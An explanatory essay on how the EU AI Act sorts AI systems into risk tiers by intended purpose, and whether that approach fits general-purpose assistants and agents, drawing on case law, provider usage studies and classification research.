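# Do the EU AI Act's use-based risk tiers fit general-purpose AI and AI agents?

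## How does the AI Act sort AI systems into tiers?

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote parts of it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, nicknamed the Omnibus. Companies outside Europe must also follow the Act if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use what their systems produce. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a convenient version of the full current text, with every addition and deletion marked.

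The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, where risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Parliament and Council assessed most of this risk in advance by writing lists of uses, so a company works out its duties largely by checking its system's purpose against those lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the result as a pyramid. A few banned practices are at the top. Below them are high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties, then systems whose makers and users must disclose that AI is involved, and finally everything else.

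### Models, systems, providers and deployers

One example can illustrate most of the terms. A company trains a large language model and uses it to build a chat assistant that has an app and can read files and search the web. A furniture retailer then buys subscriptions for its office staff.

The language model is a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning it can competently perform many distinct tasks and go into many different products. Engineers use the term *foundation model*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, finds the two terms largely synonymous, with some minor differences. A model can be general-purpose without being among the most advanced, and an advanced model could be too narrow to count.

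The assistant is an *AI system*, which the Act defines, in essence, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Because the assistant runs on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, it is also a *general-purpose AI system*.

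A *provider* is anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The company in the example is the provider of both the model and the assistant. The retailer is a *deployer* because it uses the assistant under its own authority. An employee who asks the same assistant for a dinner recipe at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

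Suppose the company now lets the assistant act as well as answer. It can log in to the retailer's email and stock system, and a manager can tell it to reorder whatever will run out by Friday and leave the steps to it. Most people would call that an *AI agent*: a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems with limited human oversight. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that it doesn't need one, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports much the same view from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but for now an agent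 goes through the same sorting as any other system.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans certain practices outright. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use software to monitor call-centre staff through their webcams and flag who seems angry or unhappy.

The European Commission counts nine banned practices. Two are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability. Another is social scoring, where someone's behaviour in one part of life leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part. The police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime from a personality profile alone. They also may not use it to scan faces live in public places, except in a few situations such as a search for an abducted child. The Act also bans scraping facial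 images from the internet to build a recognition database and using biometric data to deduce traits such as religion or sexual orientation.

The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Unusually for this law, a provider breaks the ban not only by selling a system for that purpose, but also by selling one without reasonable built-in safeguards if ordinary users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. An image generator with many legitimate uses can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to produce such material.

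### High-risk systems

Article 6 gives two routes into the high-risk tier. The first is through product safety law. Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Omnibus narrowed this route by specifying that software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered cars, aircraft and trains, where the sector's own rules apply in place of most of the Act.

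The other route, Annex III, matters more for assistants and agents. It lists uses of AI in eight areas:

| Area | Some of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions, where the law allows it |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating what students have learned; detecting cheating in tests |
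| 4. Employment and management of workers | Filtering job applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal; monitoring performance |
| 5. Essential private and public services | Deciding who gets public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
| 6. Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will reoffend |
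| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum and visa applications; assessing the risk a traveller poses |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

CV-sorting software is the standard example. Within each of the eight areas, only the specific uses listed count as high-risk. The list includes credit scoring but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud. It also covers campaign tools that try to sway voters, but not those that only plan a candidate's bus route. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas by itself, and must consider, among other factors, how autonomously a system acts. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

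A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, which means meeting one of four conditions. For example, it may be intended only to perform a narrow procedural task or to prepare for someone else's assessment. A tool that converts job applications into a common file format might qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document the decision and register the system in an EU database. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their performance at work. Much hiring and credit software profiles people in this way.

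High-risk status brings many duties, most of them for the provider. Before sale, the provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, use suitable and representative data, and write technical documentation and instructions. The system must keep logs, allow a human to oversee and stop it, and be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The provider must then assess whether the system meets these requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark familiar from electrical goods, and usually register the system. For systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside inspector.

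The deployer's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell its workers before using such a system on them.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 covers situations in which people might not realise that they are dealing with AI. The provider of the chatbot on the furniture retailer's website must ensure that customers can learn they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

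The pyramid is slightly misleading at this level, because a system can have both transparency duties and high-risk duties. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, has to meet both.

The bottom tier covers all remaining systems, such as email spam filters. The Act requires their providers and deployers only to support their staff's understanding of AI, a light duty that applies to every AI system, although the European Commission describes bottom-tier systems as free of any requirements. The Commission's estimate that they make up 85% of all AI systems also deserves little weight, because it dates from when the Commission was preparing its proposal, before ChatGPT, when most AI products did one job. It is hard to know how to count a general-purpose assistant in such a statistic.

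### A separate chapter for models

The four tiers apply to AI systems, so none of them covers the language model in the example as such. Models are covered separately in Chapter V, which was not in the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that Parliament and the Council added the chapter during the negotiations. According to the note, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

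All providers of general-purpose models have some documentation duties, with exceptions for open-source releases. If a model is capable enough to carry *systemic risk*, meaning large effects on the EU market or society that can spread at scale, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models.

### When the rules apply, and why the high-risk ones are late

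The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties, including chatbot disclosure |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of output by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
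| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The model rules thus applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

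The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties in Annex III by sixteen months, from August 2026, and those in Annex I by twelve months, from August 2027. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the official reason, which is that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were all late. The legislators reasoned that starting on time without them would have raised compliance costs by more than keeping the original dates was worth.

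Phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" give engineers very little to build to, so the Act relies on European standards bodies to turn them into specifications. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the others were still in development. The Commission was also late. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were originally due by 2 February 2026, and it published a draft on 19 May. The new dates are fixed in law, but the same problem will recur if the remaining standards are not published during 2027.

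A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to any provider or deployer. There are therefore no enforcement decisions, and any argument about how this tier will treat assistants and agents has to rely on the text of the law and the Commission's draft.

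That text fits the furniture retailer's assistant awkwardly. In one morning, staff might use it to write a product description, answer a customer's complaint in a chat window, and rank forty applicants for a warehouse job. The description raises at most a question of marking. The duty to disclose applies to the complaint, and Annex III lists ranking applicants as a use. If a manager then uploaded a recording of a team meeting and asked which employees sounded resentful, Article 5 could apply. The same software would handle all four tasks, but Annex III classifies a system by the use its provider intends, and the provider of a general-purpose assistant may intend it for almost anything.

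## What is "intended purpose", and why does the law rest on it?

Article 3(12), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of that use. The evidence for this intention is the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider means it to have, so abilities the provider doesn't intend people to use are irrelevant, as are a customer's own plans. The purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so a proper description would be "ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, with a recruiter checking each ranking" rather than "analysing text". Sales talk counts as well as formal documents. If a provider's instructions rule out hiring but its salespeople demonstrate CV ranking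 to customers, the provider will struggle to deny that hiring is an intended purpose.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that doesn't match the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad faith. If the provider of the furniture retailer's assistant sells it only for writing and research, a manager who uses it to rank forty applicants is misusing it, even if the ranking is fair. It would also be misuse if another company's AI agent gave the assistant that task.

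### Medical devices and the case law

Intended purpose comes from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers must show that a product is safe before they sell it. At that point nobody has used the product, so the manufacturer's account of what it is for is the best evidence available. The AI Act's definition most closely matches the one in medical device law. The EU's 1993 directive defined intended purpose as the use described in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The regulation that replaced it added sales statements and the clinical evaluation. The AI Act's list is almost the same, but it includes technical documentation instead of labels and clinical evaluations.

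Under these rules, two nearly identical products can have different legal status. The leading case is Brain Products (C-219/11), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in November 2012. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), a law firm's note, sets out the facts. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold researchers ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated on its website that the system was not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor, Brain Products, sold a similar system to clinics and had put it through medical certification. It argued that BioSemi had to do the same because doctors could use ActiveTwo for diagnosis.

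The Court disagreed. It held that a product doesn't need medical certification if its manufacturer did not intend it for medical use. Among other reasons, it cited a 2007 recital under which general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it. Covington noted that the Court did not explain what happens when a manufacturer sells a product to hospitals for medical use despite a label that denies this purpose. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed that a product that is by its very nature solely medical should count as a medical device whatever its manufacturer writes, but the Court didn't take this up. A similar safeguard in the AI Act would do little about general-purpose assistants used for hiring, since they have many other uses.

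Snitem (C-329/16) applied the same reasoning to software. France required special certification for programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of these programs were medical devices, so France could not demand a second approval once they had a CE mark. The Court of Justice agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). It held that a program that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect excessive doses or dangerous interactions, is a medical device even though it never acts on the patient's body. A program that only stores patient records is not a medical device, even if it is used in a medical setting, because the purpose the manufacturer defines must be specifically medical. Where a product combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones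 need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between them.

In July 2026 the Court held in Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), a case about blank hospital wristbands, that a medical device must also objectively perform a medical function, whatever the manufacturer writes. A wristband only identifies a patient, which a name badge could also do. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that the manufacturer's promotional material had cited statistics on medical errors and described how wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. The Court treated this as sales context because it did not describe a medical use of the wristband itself. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the ruling to AI and recommends assessing such products function by function. For example, a tool that transcribes a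 consultation may be purely administrative, but one that suggests a dose is more likely to be a medical device.

These rulings interpret medical device law, so they are only a guide to the AI Act. They also fit a chat assistant poorly. The software in Snitem could have separate modules, but the furniture retailer's assistant has one text box, and the same function summarises a supplier's catalogue and ranks applicants. An objective test of function wouldn't rule out many uses either, because a capable assistant can perform most of the Annex III uses that involve text. Classification then depends almost entirely on what the provider has stated.

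Even in medical device law, legislators have found intended purpose too narrow a test for some products. Citeline's *Non-Medical Brain Stimulation Devices* reports that the current regulation also covers six types of product with no intended medical purpose. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Annex XVI Products* (2023), from a coordination group of national regulators, gives the reason that these products should resemble medical devices in function and risk. A brain stimulator sold for relaxation can presumably hurt someone in much the same way as one sold for treating depression.

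### What each concept decides in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The entries in Annex III and the exemptions, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, describe what a system is intended for. When the Commission adds uses to Annex III, it must consider how widely people use such systems and whether the systems have already caused harm, so actual use has some influence over time.

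Purpose still matters after classification. The provider of a high-risk system must train it on data that is sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and test it against thresholds that suit that purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the intended purpose as part of the baseline set by the assessment before sale. If the provider later changes the purpose, this can count as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new assessment.

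Foreseeable misuse matters mainly under Article 9, on risk management, which applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Providers must evaluate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. This duty covers only risks that providers can reasonably address through development, design or technical information.

A predictable misuse therefore does not by itself make a system high-risk. A company that sells software for sorting CVs has to consider whether managers might also use it to choose whom to dismiss. Suppose another company sells a writing assistant and knows that some customers will paste CVs into it and ask for a ranking. If nothing in the company's documents or sales material presents hiring as a use, this misuse does not make the assistant high-risk, and Article 9 does not require the company to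 consider it.

The wording does not specify how firmly a provider must rule out a use. Irish law firm MHC's *Digital Health Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) lists such exclusions among the main subjects of the Commission's draft classification guidelines.

### The case for relying on purpose

The best reason for the law to rely on purpose is that risk depends on context. Software that scores the clarity of an essay is harmless in a proofreading tool, but in an admissions test it could lose someone a university place. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as weighing a system's possible harm against its legitimate purpose, and then weighing the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation, which a regulator can't do without knowing what the system is for. They point to the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception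 for medical and safety uses. The exempt uses may be just as intrusive, but there is a better reason for them.

Basing duties on purpose also keeps them proportionate. No single level of accuracy suits both recipe suggestions and credit scoring. If capability decided the tier, the provider of every capable assistant would have to meet the requirements for hiring, credit and exam marking before anyone could use it to write a product description. Similarly, the Advocate General in Brain Products thought a broader reading of the directive would have made it impossible to market products designed for research, according to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*.

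Relying on intended purpose also lets providers know their duties in advance, because they control what they write in their manuals but not what their customers do. Many high-risk duties, such as the assessment before sale, cannot be carried out on time if the provider learns only afterwards that they applied.

These arguments are strong for products with a few known uses, but for general-purpose systems they begin to support different rules. That risk depends on context is a reason to attach duties to what people actually do with a system, but the Act attaches most of them to the provider's description of what people will do. A CV sorter is usually used as described, so the distinction hardly matters there, but the furniture retailer's assistant can be used in ways that differ from its description several times in one morning. In such cases, only the argument about predictability clearly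 favours the provider's description, and it has to be weighed against the protection that job applicants lose.

### The case against it for general-purpose systems

Critics object that a general-purpose system has no single purpose to describe. This is close to the Act's own definition, which refers to such a system's "capability to serve a variety of purposes". Ferrario recommends more precise and testable statements of purpose, including for generative systems. This would work well for a hospital tool that sorts incoming patients into two priority levels. For an assistant, a precise statement would either need hundreds of entries or leave out much of what customers pay for. A vague one, such as "helping with office work", gives an assessor very little to test, and is so broad that hardly any later change would count as a change of purpose.

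In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) go further and call the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose and the concept of foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw". They argue that agents work out their own steps as they go, so a developer cannot foresee any intermediate actions. That claim seems too strong. A provider can't predict which email an agent will send, but it can easily foresee that an agent with access to a mailbox will sometimes send one it shouldn't. Article 3(13) requires only that kind of foresight. Classifying an agent whose tasks emerge while it runs is harder, and Osmond and Jego are right that the definition of intended purpose was not written with such agents in mind.

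Another objection is that providers classify their own systems. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where companies use their freedom over how to measure risk to keep systems out of the stricter tiers. Their warning is about calculations of risk, but companies have the same incentive when they state a system's purpose. For an ordinary product, sales material is a good safeguard, because it is hard to sell a CV sorter without telling customers that it sorts CVs. But customers can discover for themselves that a general-purpose assistant ranks applicants, so its provider can leave hiring out of every brochure and probably lose few sales. This is a more serious problem than the unpredictability of agents, because it arises with ordinary chat assistants that companies already use.

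Finally, some harms depend more on what a system can do than on its intended purpose. An assistant that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if its provider markets it for writing essays. The legislators accepted this point in the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

A test based on capability alone would also be incomplete. Osmond and Jego point out that an advanced model which only produces text has no agency, while an older and smaller one can have a great deal if developers run it in a loop and let it write to a database, so a model's permissions matter as well as its abilities. A capability test would also be far too broad for many Annex III uses, because almost every modern assistant can rank job applicants. The objection is a good reason to add other tests for particular dangers, but a weak reason to abandon purpose altogether.

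### A test that does not depend on purpose

The Omnibus's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material contains such a test. Besides systems intended for this, such as "nudification" apps, the new Article 5(1a) covers any system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
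- Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 12 that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability. Providers must control it, for example by cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also consider foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. Which safeguards are reasonable can depend on how providers release the system, since they can monitor and correct misuse of a web service more easily than misuse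 of an open-source model on other people's computers.

For deployers, the ban still depends on purpose. A company breaks it only if it uses a system to produce the prohibited material, so an accidental result doesn't count. A deployer can also legally use a poorly protected generator to make lawful pictures, even if the provider should never have sold it.

Article 5 already had some tests that went beyond intention. Its bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities cover systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The new test differs by considering both what a system foreseeably produces and what its provider did to prevent it. In practice, it imposes a safety duty on providers of general-purpose image generators. Under Article 9, foreseeable misuse matters only once a system is high-risk, but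 under this test it helps to decide whether a provider may sell the system at all.

This approach would be difficult to extend to all of Annex III. An inspector can enter prompts into an image generator and recognise child sexual abuse material without knowing who might request it. A ranked list of forty names is harder to judge, because the request could come from a recruiter or from a teacher preparing a class exercise. Under the same test, a provider would have to make its assistant refuse to rank people, or accept high-risk status for the whole product. That may be worth considering for a few uses, but it would bring back the full proportionality problem.

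The legislators used the same amending law to strengthen the role of purpose in defining safety components. Recital 7 explains that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A system now performs a *safety function* only if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that a lift manufacturer intends only to shorten waiting times therefore has no safety function.

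However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. If a fault in the waiting-time software could make the lift move with its doors open, the software would be a safety component however the manufacturer described it. This also matters for critical infrastructure, where Annex III refers to safety components. Hiring, credit scoring and education have no equivalent rule, so the classification of a general-purpose assistant in these areas depends on the purpose its provider gives it, even if it could do serious harm.

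## How often are general-purpose systems put to high-risk uses?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published large studies of what people do with their assistants. None sorts conversations by the uses listed in Annex III, so there is no direct figure for how often, for example, managers rank applicants or teachers mark exams with a general assistant. Based on the rough upper limits the studies allow in a few areas, Annex III uses are probably a small share of what people ask assistants to do, but the number of people affected could still be large.

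### What the providers' logs record

The studies use similar methods. The provider samples conversations, a language model assigns each one to a category, and the researchers see only the totals, which protects users' privacy. Many of the categories come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET describes kinds of work, such as editing documents or analysing data, while Annex III mostly describes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Most editing and analysis is unrelated to such decisions.

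The main study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers the period up to July 2025 and, according to OpenAI, draws on 1.5 million conversations. Over that period, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share kept falling until at least December 2025. Personal users are not deployers, so fewer than a third of the messages in the study could be a deployer's high-risk use. However, the study's categories are very coarse. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* notes that 81% of the work-related messages fall under two broad activities.

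*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organisations, each of which had adopted the product six months earlier. Companies buy and administer this version of ChatGPT centrally. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Large shares also used it for legal work, data analysis, and financial or tax tasks. Many messages fitted none of the main categories.

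*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that comes with Word and Outlook. The newest sessions were from February 2026. Staff in human resources and administration mostly had Copilot refine text (31% of their prompts) or answer questions (28%). They asked for analytical reasoning in only 4%. Microsoft left out educational institutions and data covered by its EU Data Boundary, so the study reveals little about teachers or European companies, the users that matter most here.

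In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified what its assistant Claude produced. Of the work-related conversations, 20% led to a document or report, 9% to an explanation, 7% to a draft email, and 6% to an analysis or summary. A shortlist of applicants could be a report, an analysis or an email, so these categories don't show how often Claude was put to high-risk uses.

### Rough ceilings

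An earlier edition, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), sorted conversations by the occupation whose tasks they resembled. It covered the Claude.ai chat assistant and the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Some of its categories, and one of Microsoft's, are broad enough to include Annex III uses. The shares below come from the studies, but their match to Annex III is an inference from what each category covers.

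| Category | Share | Listed uses it could include | Other work it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and library tasks, Claude.ai | 12.3% of conversations | Marking; admissions; detecting cheating | Tutoring; lesson plans |
| Education and library tasks, Claude API | 3.6% of traffic | The same | Teaching software |
| Office and administrative tasks, Claude API | About 10% of traffic | Checking eligibility for benefits; processing loan applications | Data entry; scheduling; letters |
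| Analytical reasoning by HR and administrative staff, Copilot | 4% of their prompts | Comparing applicants; evaluating performance | Budgets; staff surveys |

The ceiling is most useful for education. Marking, admissions and cheating detection are unlikely to exceed 12.3% of conversations on Claude.ai, and are probably far below that because the same category includes tutoring and lesson planning. The limit isn't strict, because some of these uses may be classified elsewhere. David Deming, an economist who worked on the consumer ChatGPT study, told Harvard Gazette (2025) that educators' most common use was documenting or recording information rather than teaching. A teacher's request for written feedback on thirty essays might be counted as documenting.

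There is no comparable upper limit for hiring, because the official US classification of occupations puts recruiters under business and financial operations, HR assistants under office support, and HR managers under management, and no single share covers all three. The 4% for HR staff suggests that few of their requests involve comparing people. But that figure leaves out managers in other departments, who also choose whom to hire, and Microsoft's classifier could treat "which of these applicants has worked in a warehouse?" as a request for information rather than a comparison of people.

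Rare uses can also disappear from the results. Microsoft's researchers dropped any work activity that made up less than 0.05% of the total, to avoid reporting false matches. That cutoff is sensible for a study of ordinary office work, but in a sample as large as the ChatGPT Enterprise one, 0.05% would be about 4,300 messages. If each message asked for a ranking of forty applicants, as the furniture retailer's manager did, they would cover more than 170,000 applications. The share of messages is a poor guide to how many people a use affects, because someone can send ten messages to polish one email but needs only one to rank forty people.

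### From an output to a decision

Even a perfect count of such requests would not show how often they changed what happened to someone. *Work at the Frontier*, by two OpenAI researchers (Chin and Richmond, 2026), analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight groups of occupations, including human resources. The researchers could not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether a specialist reviewed it. The conversation would look the same whether the retailer's manager glanced at the ranking and then read all forty applications, or invited the top five and rejected everyone else.

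Providers often don't know who is asking, either. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify its users' jobs from their requests. Someone who uploads a CV may be a recruiter or an applicant who wants to improve it, and only the recruiter's use is on the list.

Looking only at people with the relevant job titles would not be enough to measure high-risk use. Chin and Richmond found that 16.8% of messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the sender's. Among users with a typical volume of messages, the share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. One explanation they suggest is that people in small firms have no specialist to hand the work to. A small firm without an HR department is a likely place for people to use a general assistant to screen applicants, although the study did not measure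 this.

### Surveys and unsanctioned use

Logs from company products don't include the work that employees do elsewhere. The ChatGPT Enterprise data, for example, exclude personal accounts. Chin and Richmond took their messages from individual accounts, but identified the users' occupations from their ChatGPT Business profiles. Some people evidently do work on an individual account despite also having a company one. Their employers may have allowed this or not known about it.

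Surveys can collect information that usage logs can't, such as whether a ranking decided who got an interview. But Chatterji and colleagues note in their enterprise study that people may misremember or misreport their use. An employee who breaks company policy by pasting CVs into a personal account has a good reason not to mention it, and someone answering for head office may not know about it. A useful survey of employers, schools, lenders or public authorities would therefore have to ask individual staff, anonymously, which tool they used, at which step, and whether anyone checked the result.

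Survey evidence suggests that people use general assistants for health questions even where specialised products exist. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. Of those users, about 72% had used ChatGPT and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. The paper attributes the use of general assistants partly to healthcare organisations' caution in adopting AI. Looking up health information is not an Annex III use, so these figures can't be applied to hiring or credit. However, a firm that already pays for a general assistant and has no specialised recruitment software could easily use the assistant for hiring.

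### What developers sell agents for

For agents, there is better evidence of what developers advertise than of what customers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. It covers fewer systems in more depth than its predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which was the first public database of deployed agents. The researchers selected the 30 from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents and corrections from developers. They did not test the agents' behaviour or observe customers.

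Developers advertised 11 of the 30 agents in the index for automating workflows across business functions such as HR, sales, support and IT, and 12 for research. Seven developers emphasised operating websites and apps to fill in forms, place orders or make bookings. Of these uses, HR comes closest to Annex III, but automating HR could mean filtering job applications or just sending new employees their contracts. So at most 11 agents had hiring or staff management among their main advertised uses. Such advertising is also evidence of an agent's intended purpose.

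The index also illustrates that an agent's advertised purpose may do little to limit what it can do. It included only agents that could perform general-purpose tasks in practice, regardless of how they were marketed. Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming, but it qualified because it can do many other kinds of work by writing and running code.

Agents may also make the usage studies less informative. Staufer and colleagues found six business agents that, once a customer has set them up, can start work when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, and finish without human involvement. If the email is a job application, nobody has to type a request, so a study of users' messages could miss the task. Surveys about agents have often been too general to show how many uses are high-risk. McKinsey asked 1,993 companies in mid-2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at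 least experimenting with agents, but that could mean anything from taking meeting notes to evaluating staff.

### Attempts to classify real products

Other researchers have tried to place existing products in the Act's tiers. In March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, the German organisation appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a study of 106 AI systems for use in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and listed the other 40% as unclear, so the high-risk share could have been as high as 58%. The study grouped the difficult cases under critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product law. By September 2024, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown to 641 systems.

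A larger 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups. A language model classified each use, and people with legal expertise reviewed the results. The study then assigned each startup to the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. Depending on how the other 69 turn out, between 23% and 34% of all 628 would be high-risk. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

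The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% doesn't necessarily mean the law has become easier to apply. The first study used drafts of the Act and counted systems, whereas the second used the final text and counted companies. In the second study, a startup with one clearly high-risk product and several doubtful ones would count as high-risk rather than unclear.

Counting companies by their riskiest use also raises the high-risk share, so the share is not directly comparable with the Commission's estimate. The researchers raised it further by ignoring the exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk. They expected the Omnibus to change only the dates, but it also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some of the startups may no longer be high-risk.

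Among the 111 startups that the institute identified as building generative AI, 12.6% were high-risk and 59.5% had transparency duties. The high-risk share for the rest works out to about 29%. But the researchers classified startups by what the companies said about their products, so the lower share doesn't show that generative AI is safer. A startup that sells a writing assistant would count as low-risk or as having transparency duties, even if half its customers used it to rank applicants.

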